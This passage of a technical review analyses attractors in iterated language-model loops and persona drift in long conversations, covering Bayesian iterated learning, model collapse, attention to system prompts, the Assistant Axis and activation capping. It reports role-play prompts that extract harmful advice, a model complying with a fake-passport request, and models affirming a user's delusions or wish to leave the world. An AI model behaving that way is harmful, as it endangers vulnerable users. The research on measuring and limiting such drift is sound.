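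A few longer runs suggest that a loop may not have a fixed endpoint. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the images became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic motif several hundred cycles later. Physicists call such states metastable: a system stays in one for a long time until a rare fluctuation moves it into another. A forecast of where such a loop ends up therefore has to specify a number of cycles. At cycle 100, the best forecast is the motif the run has already reached. Over thousands of cycles, it would be the fraction of time spent in each motif, but nobody can estimate that from runs that switch once or not at all.

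## Attractors as the model's prior expectations

The attractor locations in the previous section came from lines fitted to finished chains. A theory from the study of language evolution predicts such locations in advance. It holds that whatever passes along a chain of learners drifts toward what the learners expected before seeing any data.

In what linguists call iterated learning, one learner hears some sentences, works out a language that could have produced them, and speaks it to the next learner, who has no other evidence. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which every learner follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

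### Why the chain ends at the prior

Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis about what produced the data, such as a particular language, and $d$ for the data. Each learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing anything. The likelihood $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker who holds $h$ produces $d$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

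$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The learner then samples a hypothesis from its posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.7 gets picked 70% of the time. The learner produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data. All learners share the same prior and use the correct likelihood.

Each hypothesis depends only on the one before it, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain. To see that the prior is its stationary distribution, suppose that one learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The next learner then sees data $d$ with probability $P(d)$, by the definition above. Having seen $d$, it picks hypothesis $h'$ with probability $P(d \mid h')P(h')/P(d)$. Multiplying these and adding up over all possible data gives

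$$\sum_d P(d)\,\frac{P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d)} = P(h') \sum_d P(d \mid h') = P(h').$$

$P(d)$ cancels, and the last sum is 1 because a speaker of $h'$ must produce some data. So the next learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability.

A chain that starts from a different distribution still converges on this distribution if it can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not alternate in a fixed cycle. The first condition fails when two languages never overlap and speakers never make mistakes, because no data from one language can then lead a learner to the other, and the chain keeps the language it started with. When both conditions hold, the influence of the first text fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step.

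### Rate and location from one prior

Suppose learners estimate how often speakers use the first of two names for an object. The hypothesis is a proportion $\theta$, and the data are $k$ uses of that name in $n$ utterances. A convenient prior is the Beta$(a, b)$ distribution, which has the same effect as $a + b$ imaginary earlier utterances, $a$ of them with the first name. The posterior is then Beta$(a + k,\, b + n - k)$, with mean $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$.

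If the previous learner's proportion was $\theta(t)$, then $k$ is $n\,\theta(t)$ on average. The expected next proportion is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,\theta(t) + \frac{a}{n+a+b}.$$

This is the linear rule from the first section. The carry-over is $n/(n+a+b)$ and the attractor location is $a/(a+b)$, the mean of the prior. With a Beta(2, 8) prior and ten utterances per generation, the carry-over is 10/20 = 0.5 and the location is 0.2. Chains that start at 0.9 should average 0.55, 0.38 and 0.29 in the next three generations.

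| Prior | Utterances passed on | Carry-over | Location | Half-life (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 8) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 90 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 10 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 7.3 |

The theory thus predicts, as a fitted line cannot, that passing on more data should slow the drift without moving the attractor. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, proved that with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the same factor $n/(n+2)$ determines how fast the whole distribution converges, not only its average. With $n = 100$ observations per step, the chain is still far from its stationary distribution after 50 steps and close to it after 200.

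Under a Beta(2, 8) prior, individual chains vary around their mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The Beta(0.2, 0.8) prior in the last row of the table puts most of its probability near 0 and 1. At any given time, most of its chains are near 0 and a minority are near 1, with few near 0.2.

Experiments with people show both patterns. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) showed Berkeley students objects that each had two made-up names, then had them choose a name for each object ten times. Single learners roughly reproduced the proportions they had seen, but in ten chains of five students, every object had only one name by the fourth generation. When the task was to predict coin flips, nine of ten chains that started from a 9-to-1 split moved toward an even one. The best-fitting priors were Beta(0.026, 0.026) for words and Beta(4.38, 4.38) for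 coins.

For words, that prior implies a carry-over of 0.995. Chains move quickly to one name or the other, but which name depends on the starting proportions for more than a hundred generations. In any experiment of realistic length, the system therefore looks as if it has two attractors with separate basins.

### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

The theorem requires learners to sample hypotheses from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis under the posterior, and the result changes considerably.

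In their example there are two languages, and each learner hears one utterance. Suppose the languages agree about half of the time, speakers err 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6. Among learners who sample, 60% speak the first language in the long run. Among learners who maximise, the figure is 95%, and it stays at 95% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95. For maximising learners, the endpoint depends on the overlap between the languages and the error rate, and the prior determines only which language is favoured, so the endpoint is a poor estimate of the prior. The carry-over differs much less, at 0.40 for sampling and 0.45 for maximising.

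To make a forecast, we therefore need to know both what the learner expects and how it turns evidence into an answer. For language models, we can't determine the second from the sampling temperature alone, because a model can draw its tokens at random and still give nearly the same answer every time if almost all the probability is on one answer.

### GPT-4 as the learner

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) replaced the human learners with GPT-4. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and they asked about a man of that age in a fresh prompt. GPT-4 supplied only the hypotheses, so the researchers controlled exactly how much information passed along the chain. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for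 each task at temperature 1.

Other everyday tasks covered film takings, film running times, poem lengths, cake baking times and the reigns of pharaohs. The most common answers matched those from earlier chains of human participants, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye because only plots of the human data were available. The distributions differed for pharaohs. People tend to overestimate how long they reigned, and GPT-4 gave more accurate answers.

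Zhu and Griffiths used causal judgments to test separately whether the endpoint is GPT-4's own prior, since agreement with people does not show this. In the chains, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, given results from 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein and 16 unexposed ones. Afterwards, they asked GPT-4 for single judgments with samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments and compared its answers with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors.

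| | Uniform prior | "Sparse and strong" prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein turns gene on: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Protein turns gene on: error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein turns gene off: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Protein turns gene off: error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The "sparse and strong" prior comes from research on human reasoning and favours a few powerful causes. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior from the chains did best on three of the four measures, but it was only slightly better than a uniform prior, which includes no assumptions about the protein.

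Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered the model's implicit prior, but the recovered prior's advantage over the uniform prior is too small to be strong evidence for this. Their test also uses the end of a chain to predict single answers. To forecast the end of a chain, researchers would have to do the reverse and measure the prior from single answers first.

### A prior that may not exist

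The main difficulty appears in the coin task, where GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then drew ten new flips for the next round, using the predicted proportion as the probability of heads. The chains drifted toward all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths read this as a prior for extreme proportions and compared it with the human word chains, but the human coin chains of Reali and Griffiths had drifted toward an even split.

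Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation, in which the model has no prior and repeats the proportion in its input, so that three heads in ten become 30 in 100. In the beta-binomial formula this means $a = b = 0$, which gives a carry-over of 1 and no attractor location. The average over many chains stays the same, but each chain drifts randomly until it draws ten heads or no heads, and then it can never leave that state. A chain that starts with three heads in ten has a 30% chance of ending at all heads. Starting points that average one half, like those of Zhu and Griffiths, produce two equal peaks that look like a prior for biased coins, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

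They tested the idea by starting chains from every count between 0 and 10 heads, with six models.

- GPT-4o-mini behaved as the copying rule predicts, and the share of chains at all heads matched the starting proportion.
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around an even split from any start.
- Llama 3.1 70B settled toward low proportions of heads from any start.
- GPT-4o ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one trap. Gemma 2 2B showed the mirror image.

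In the life expectancy task, all six models converged on similar distributions from different starting points. GPT-4o-mini therefore behaved like a learner with prior expectations here, although it had behaved like a copier in another task.

Dependence on the starting point doesn't prove that a model is copying, though. A true sampler with the Beta(0.026, 0.026) prior that Reali and Griffiths fitted for words would still keep 94% of its starting deviation after 12 steps. The answers at a single step distinguish sampling from copying better. Shown three heads in ten flips, that sampler would give answers averaging about 30 in 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, whereas a copier would answer 30 every time.

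The copying rule accurately predicted what share of GPT-4o-mini's chains would end at each extreme from each starting point. The predictions came from the model's one-step behaviour and did not involve a prior.

### Chains that retrain the model

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied iterated learning to model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on their own output. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on text, had each model write 50,000 new passages, and trained the next generation on those passages, for ten generations. Every generation started from the same base model so that each learner had the same prior.

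To estimate the speed of convergence, they fitted an exponential decay, $e^{-\lambda n}$, to the size of the change in generation $n$. For Llama 2, $\lambda$ was about 0.18 when they passed on all the text, and about 0.09 when they passed on only the best 70%, as judged by a larger model on tests such as question answering. These rates correspond to carry-overs of 0.84 and 0.91 per generation, and half-lives of 3.9 and 7.7 generations.

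Guo and colleagues retrained the model on thousands of passages at every generation, whereas a conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The rates therefore do not directly measure drift in conversations, and 0.18 cannot be used as a drift rate per turn.

The fit is also hard to reconcile with their scores. The share of verb forms that follow regular patterns rose by 0.02 in the first generation and by about 0.023 per generation between the seventh and the tenth. At a rate of 0.18, the later changes should have been about a quarter as large as the first. Their compositionality score, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31, but a single exponential approach to an attractor cannot reverse direction.

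Their comparison of two starting points gives better support for convergence. Chains that began with ordinary text scored 0.41 on compositionality at the start, and those that began with artificially regular text scored 0.52. After ten generations, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. The gap shrank by about 16% per generation, close to the fitted rate, although rounding makes this estimate imprecise. The starting text had less effect over time, but both sets of scores were still falling after ten generations, so their endpoint is unknown.

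Guo and colleagues also reduced the number of passages to 5,000, which should speed up convergence. They report that the chains settled by generation 15 instead of an estimated 25 to 30. Convergence sped up, as expected, but the beta-binomial model predicts a much larger effect. In that model, a carry-over of 0.84 with 50,000 observations would fall to 0.34 with 5,000, and the chains would be within 1% of their endpoint after about four generations. The formula may not apply, because passages are not independent coin flips. Guo and colleagues describe the link to iterated learning as a structural correspondence, and leave open when fine-tuning resembles sampling from a posterior. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* compares its own retrained networks to learners who maximise, whose endpoints depend on more than the prior.

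### Whether a prior carries over to another prompt

Perez and colleagues defined attractors as fixed points partly because they doubt that language models have priors in the way humans do. This definition requires no assumptions about a model's priors, but researchers can locate an attractor only by running the chains.

An earlier definition of the prior by Griffiths and Kalish answers part of this objection. In their account, a prior summarises how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, whatever the reason, including limited memory or the learning method itself. The learner need not consciously hold it as a belief, so a language model can have a prior in this sense without resembling a human mind.

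Human priors also vary with the task. Reali and Griffiths found opposite priors for words and coins. In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) tested 512 people and found that they removed more variation when they had to track more items at once, and when the items were words instead of marbles. Forecasting a human chain would therefore require measuring the prior for that particular task.

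The same seems to hold for language models, which limits what the theory can predict. Zhu and Griffiths repeated their causal chains with four other cover stories, including one about detectors for a special pencil lead, and each time the result resembled human priors for that story. This suggests that expectations about causes transfer between similar prompts, but they estimated a new prior for each story rather than using the first to predict the rest. Perez and colleagues found similar attractor strengths and locations when they reworded their instructions, so small wording changes may not matter much.

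If a looser instruction only reduced how much of the original text was passed on, the theory would predict faster convergence on the same attractor. In the telephone-game chains, looser instructions did strengthen the pull, but the attractor for positivity also moved. Either the instruction changed the prior or the models were not behaving like Bayesian samplers, and the endpoints alone are not enough to tell which.

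A proper test would measure the prior without running a chain. In the naming example, single answers to different values of $k$ and $n$ are enough to estimate $a$ and $b$, which determine the carry-over and the location for any amount of data. For prediction tasks, *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a related method that fits a simple statistical model to a language model's answers to recover the parameters it implicitly uses. Researchers could make the estimates under one prompt and run the chains under another. None of these studies did so.

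Even a successful test would apply only to transmission chains. In a chat, the early turns stay in the input and still count as evidence. If a Bayesian learner in the naming example kept all the earlier utterances, its estimate would not, on average, move back toward the prior mean, and it would settle wherever the first few turns happened to take it.

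## Measured persona drift over turns and what drives it

Assigned personas fade in chats even though the system prompt stays in the model's input, and a model can also drift from its default persona. Researchers have tracked this drift with test questions, judges' ratings and measurements inside the network, and have proposed different causes.

### Eight rounds with Llama 2

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might have to answer in French while the other had to sound joyful. The 100 prompts also covered characters to play, facts to remember and fixed answer formats.

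To test the persona at a given round, they copied the transcript up to that point and replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. In this example, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The answer never entered the real conversation, so the test could not affect the drift.

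In tests across 200 conversations, Llama 2 followed its own system prompt less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 held its persona better, but its score still fell by 10%.

### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt. To produce a token, a model of this kind combines information from all the tokens before it. Many units called attention heads each give every earlier token a weight, and the weights in one head add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

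$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{system prompt}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $i$ receives when the model produces token $t$. If a head spread its weights evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get half of the attention in a 200-token conversation and a twentieth in a 2,000-token one.

When they tracked this share in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations, it instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Length alone would have made the share fall during replies too, so the partner's text seems to cause the drop.

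One explanation of persona drift uses a simplified network that has attention but lacks some other components. Each token is a vector, and the system prompt's vectors point in similar directions, so they lie within a narrow cone. Attention adds vectors together with positive weights. If the network's other operations also keep vectors inside the cone, everything the model writes stays in the cone, close to the system prompt. The conversation partner's tokens come from outside the cone and widen it.

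Li and colleagues prove that if the partner's tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after about $4D$ tokens, where $D$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. For Llama 2 70B, $D$ is 8,192, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window. The proof therefore illustrates the idea but cannot explain a decline within eight rounds.

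Attention decay also cannot yet forecast drift, because no formula connects the attention share to the persona score. But the explanation could be tested by varying message length. If the partner's text is responsible, long messages should cause more drift than short ones over the same number of turns.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called split-softmax, which replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ in every head, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32, and the share of everything else falls from 0.90 to 0.68. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages, and with running the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerating the difference. All three methods lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test, so Li and colleagues compared settings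 that lowered it by the same amount.

At equal loss, split-softmax kept the persona at least as stable overall as the alternatives. It did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones. If falling attention to the system prompt causes the drift, restoring that attention should help most in the later rounds, when it has fallen furthest. The experiment therefore shows that more attention to a system prompt strengthens the persona, but it is weaker evidence that falling attention causes the drift.

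### Distance from the first answer

A program can check for French, but a personality is harder to score. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compare a model's answers with its own earlier answers instead. They ask a model playing a person in need of advice about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation starts, and ask again at later turns. If $E(A)$ is the embedding of an answer, drift at turn $t$ is

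$$1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big).$$

The distance between two answers is 0 if they are identical and grows as their meanings diverge. Any rewording also produces a positive distance, so a single value is weak evidence of drift. A rise from turn to turn is more informative, and the distances for GPT-4o-mini rise over conversations of up to 20 messages.

Luo and Laban then changed only the speaker labels in the transcript. Normally, both models receive the same transcript with role labels. In the changed version, a program relabeled the transcript for each model so that its own messages appeared under "self" and the other model's under "partner". Across three conversations for each of 50 personas, the new labels reduced GPT-4o-mini's average drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, drift fell by similar amounts on concerns and emotions,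 but by less than 0.01 on motivations.

The new labels had a much larger effect on "echoing", in which a model takes over its partner's role. With the standard transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations across the nine pairings of the three models, with the highest rate when GPT-4o-mini played both sides. The new labels reduced the rate to zero in every pairing.

Some of the drift in simulated conversations may therefore come from models losing track of who said what, which is a fault of the experimental setup. That confusion probably does not explain why Llama 2 adopted its partner's instruction, since Li and colleagues gave each copy the transcript from its own side.

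### Reminders in 28-message conversations

Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated that stretch on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders of the persona, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

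The team tested reminders that varied in timing and content. Some came on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Others came only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder was either the full persona again, a two-sentence instruction to remember it, or an instruction that another model wrote based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. Each reminder stayed in the transcript for only one reply.

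| Reminder | First score | Last score | Change per rating after the second | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Full persona, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Two sentences, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
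| Tailored instruction, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Sending reminders only when drift appeared gave no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The difference was 0.11 points per rating (95% interval −0.08 to 0.29). Drift triggered reminders often, so these conversations received at least as many as those on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder.

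The 87% figure calls for caution because the model that wrote the tailored instructions was given scores on the same 18 symptoms used to measure the outcome, and it aimed to match their values at the first rating. It may have taught the student to match those scores without making the portrayal more faithful in other ways.

The fixed schedules also show how long a reminder's effect lasts. When the full persona was repeated, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 over intervals without one. The second figure includes the steep initial decline, which was about 8 points in the conversations without reminders. If the reminded conversations began with a similar fall, their two later intervals without a reminder averaged a loss of about 3.8 points, more than the usual 2.39. An interval with a reminder therefore ended about 3.2 points higher than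 it would have at the usual rate, and about 1.4 of those points were lost over the next interval. By this estimate, more than half of the gain remained at the next rating, although the reminder was no longer in the transcript. The reply it had produced was still there and may have helped to sustain the persona.

The measured decline doesn't settle where the score would end up in a longer conversation. Of the curves that Leins and colleagues tried, two straight lines fitted best, a steep one up to the second rating and a shallower one after it. If the second line continued, the score would reach zero, the bottom of the scale, about 13 messages after the conversations ended. The linear rule from the first section can also match the first two scores and the last one, with a carry-over of about 0.62 per rating and an attractor location near 6. Like other models in which drift returns to an equilibrium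 level, it predicts that the score would flatten out.

It is also unclear how much of the decline reflects a failing persona. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and the friend's questions never restated the student's symptoms. A person with ADHD might mention fewer symptoms as the conversation went on, but the study included no human conversations for comparison.

### An axis for the default persona

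All of these measurements use text the model writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside the network and studied the default persona, which they call the Assistant. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model discarded answers that did not express the role and separated full impersonations from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. While a model writes, each of its layers holds a vector of activations for the current token. They averaged these vectors over the tokens of each role's remaining answers to get one role vector, or two if the role had enough answers of both kinds.

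The direction along which the role vectors differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The model's ordinary answers, without a role, were close to the consultant's end. To get a direction that did not depend on this pattern appearing in every model, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

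$$v = \text{mean activation of ordinary answers} - \text{mean of the full role vectors}.$$

A reply's position is the average projection of its activations onto $v$, so a high value means the model is close to its default persona. This reduces each turn to one number, as in the linear example of the first section, but here the number comes from the network rather than a judge.

The axis also affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models answered prompts that assign them a role to extract harmful advice. These prompts normally succeed 65% to 89% of the time. Pushing activations toward the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer. Pushing them away from it made models more likely to claim a human biography or, at the extreme, write mystical prose.

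### Which conversations drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to simulate users in coding, writing and therapy-like conversations, and in philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each combination of tested model, simulated user and subject. The tested models had no system prompt.

In coding conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end. They were mostly stable in writing conversations too, apart from some drift in Gemma. In therapy and philosophy conversations, the models moved well away from the Assistant end. This happened with all three simulated users, so it does not depend on one user's habits.

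Attention decay in its original form cannot explain this drift, because there was no system prompt for the model to attend to less over time. The number of turns cannot explain it either, since coding conversations of similar length stayed stable.

The size of the drift may not carry over to real users. The simulated users' instructions began with a request to evoke "interesting persona behavior" from their partner, which probably led them to push harder than most people would. The simulated users could also end a conversation early, and the averages include any turn reached by at least ten conversations. The later part of a curve may therefore describe an unusual subset of conversations. Comparing the same conversations throughout would avoid this.

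Lu and colleagues also sorted the user messages by the position of the replies that followed. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. Its replies had low positions after messages that pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked what its existence felt like, disclosed emotional distress, or requested writing in a particular voice.

### Message or memory

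Given this pattern, drift may have little to do with the number of turns. If a user gradually moved from discussing homework to discussing loneliness, the measured persona would shift gradually even if the model responded only to the latest message.

Lu and colleagues tested this by embedding about 15,000 user messages per model and fitting a linear regression. The latest message predicted the position of the next reply well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

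The two figures do not establish this, as a small calculation shows. Take a model with no memory at all, in which

$$x(t) = m(t) + e(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the position, $m(t)$ is the effect of the latest message and $e(t)$ is independent noise. Let $q$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that comes from $m$, which is the first $R^2$. If successive messages are unrelated, the change $x(t) - x(t-1)$ has twice the variance of $x$, because the variances of the two positions add. The latest message explains the same amount of variance as before, so the $R^2$ for changes is $q/2$, or between 0.27 and 0.39, well above the reported 0.10.

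But messages in one conversation resemble each other. Suppose that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of $r$. The latest message then partly reveals the previous one, and only the difference between them can explain a change. The $R^2$ for changes becomes

$$\frac{(1-r)^2\,q}{2\,(1 - rq)}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $q = 0.65$, the middle of the reported range, this is $0.25 \times 0.65 / 1.35$, or 0.12. A memoryless process therefore produces roughly both reported figures.

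So does a process with plenty of memory. Add a carry-over $s$, so that part of the previous position survives:

$$x(t) = s\,x(t-1) + m(t) + e(t).$$

The table gives three versions of this model. In each, the noise is set so that the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position.

| Carry-over $s$ | Correlation of successive message effects | $R^2$ for position | $R^2$ for change | Correlation of successive positions |
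|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The regressions of Lu and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases. The higher message correlations are quite plausible, because the regressions combine all four subjects and a conversation about code usually stays about code. Differences between subjects also inflate the first $R^2$. A regression that only separated messages about programming from messages about grief could predict the position fairly well but would be useless for predicting changes within a conversation.

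The figures are evidence against one kind of memory, in which each message simply adds a shift to the previous position. If that were how drift worked, a message should predict the change in position better than the position itself, unless the shifts within a conversation were almost identical.

The missing test is a regression that predicts position from both the latest message and the previous position. The coefficient on the previous position would estimate $s$ directly, and would be 0, 0.3 or 0.5 in the three cases above. Lu and colleagues already have the data to run this regression separately for each subject and check its forecasts on new conversations, which would show whether including the previous position improves the predictions.

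A positive coefficient could still mislead if the previous position reflected something about the message that the embedding missed, such as its tone. A better test would be to send the same message after a coding conversation and after a therapy conversation, and compare the positions of the two replies. Without memory, the positions should match, apart from noise.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence on how such a memory could work. It replays one of the drifting conversations with Qwen 3 32B and forces the activations toward the Assistant, but only while the model writes its replies. While the model processed the user's messages, its position on the axis was largely the same with and without the forcing. The persona was therefore not active continuously from one reply to the next. Any memory would have to pass through the transcript or through the stored results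 of earlier computations, which the network uses when it writes. The paper raises the second possibility but does not test it.

Forecasts of drift depend on the size of the carry-over. If it is near zero, the model reaches its new position as soon as the user changes the subject, so forecasting drift means forecasting what the user will write next. If it is 0.5, half of an earlier deviation would remain one turn after the user returned to ordinary questions. Even without memory in the network, the user can create a feedback loop by responding to what the model says, as when each side becomes more intimate in reply to the other.

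### A floor under the position

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a lowest permitted position $\tau$ and changes an activation vector $h$ by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto it. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2 and the rule adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In the terms of a dynamical model, capping puts a boundary on the state. It leaves alone whatever pushes the model away from the Assistant and stops the movement at the boundary.

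They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of ordinary and role-playing answers. This was close to the average for ordinary answers, so capping probably raises the positions of many ordinary answers too. They capped eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, after finding that one layer was not enough.

On 1,100 of the role-based prompts for harmful advice, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. These prompts act in a single turn, so the result does not measure drift. The evidence for long conversations comes from replaying a few transcripts with capping applied and the original user messages unchanged. In one, Qwen originally told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but answered more cautiously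 with capping. In another, Llama originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised signs of serious distress. These replays do not show how users would have reacted to the changed replies.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages, so the same boundary $\tau$ can be too strict in one language and too loose in another.

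### What the position leaves out

Capping can stabilise the persona only to the extent that the axis captures it. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long sessions in which models work as coding agents. Qwen 3 32B's position on the axis was different at the end of a long session than at a fresh start. When the researchers added back varying amounts of this difference at layer 32, up to all of it, the position returned smoothly toward the Assistant, but a judge's score of the model's behaviour did not recover. They changed only one layer, whereas capping needed several, so a broader intervention might have worked.

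Lu and colleagues saw little drift in 15 turns of coding, but that does not guarantee stability over a full working day.

One of their own case studies supports the same conclusion. When a user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, its position moved far from the Assistant end. The user then asked ordinary questions about how to research investments, and the position returned to its normal range. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an Assistant attractor, but the questions themselves may have moved the model back, since questions of this kind keep a model near the Assistant end. An attractor would have to bring the model back without such questions.

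When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. It had complied consistently before, so the return had some effect. Still, a model that had never received the role would probably have refused more often, since without such prompts the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of comparable questions. The position looked normal, but the broker's role was still in the transcript and continued to influence the answers, which a forecast based on the position alone would not have predicted.

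## Drift as return to an equilibrium level

If conversations behave like the linear example in the first section, drift slows and stops at a fixed level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that this happens. The models they tested stayed at a roughly constant distance from a stronger model, and reminders of the task reduced that distance. The paper attributes this to a restoring force that pulls a conversation back harder the further it has drifted. This explanation needs separate evidence, because the distance could stay constant without such a force.

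### Distance from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues describe each turn by one number, the divergence $D_t$. The model under test and a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read the same conversation, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $q_t(y)$ is the tested model's probability for token $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and large if the tested model favours tokens that the reference model considers unlikely. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a formal word a probability of 0.9 and a casual one 0.1. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51, and one that reverses GPT-4.1's preference has a divergence of 1.76.

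This measures the gap between two models, which is not quite the same as drift. Models with different writing habits already differ at the first turn. GPT-4.1 also reads the tested model's earlier replies and may adapt to them. If a pirate persona faded five turns ago, both models may now predict ordinary assistant prose, and the divergence would be small even though the persona is gone. GPT-4.1 has the original goal in its input, which should limit this effect but may not remove it.

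### Conflicting instructions and simulated customers

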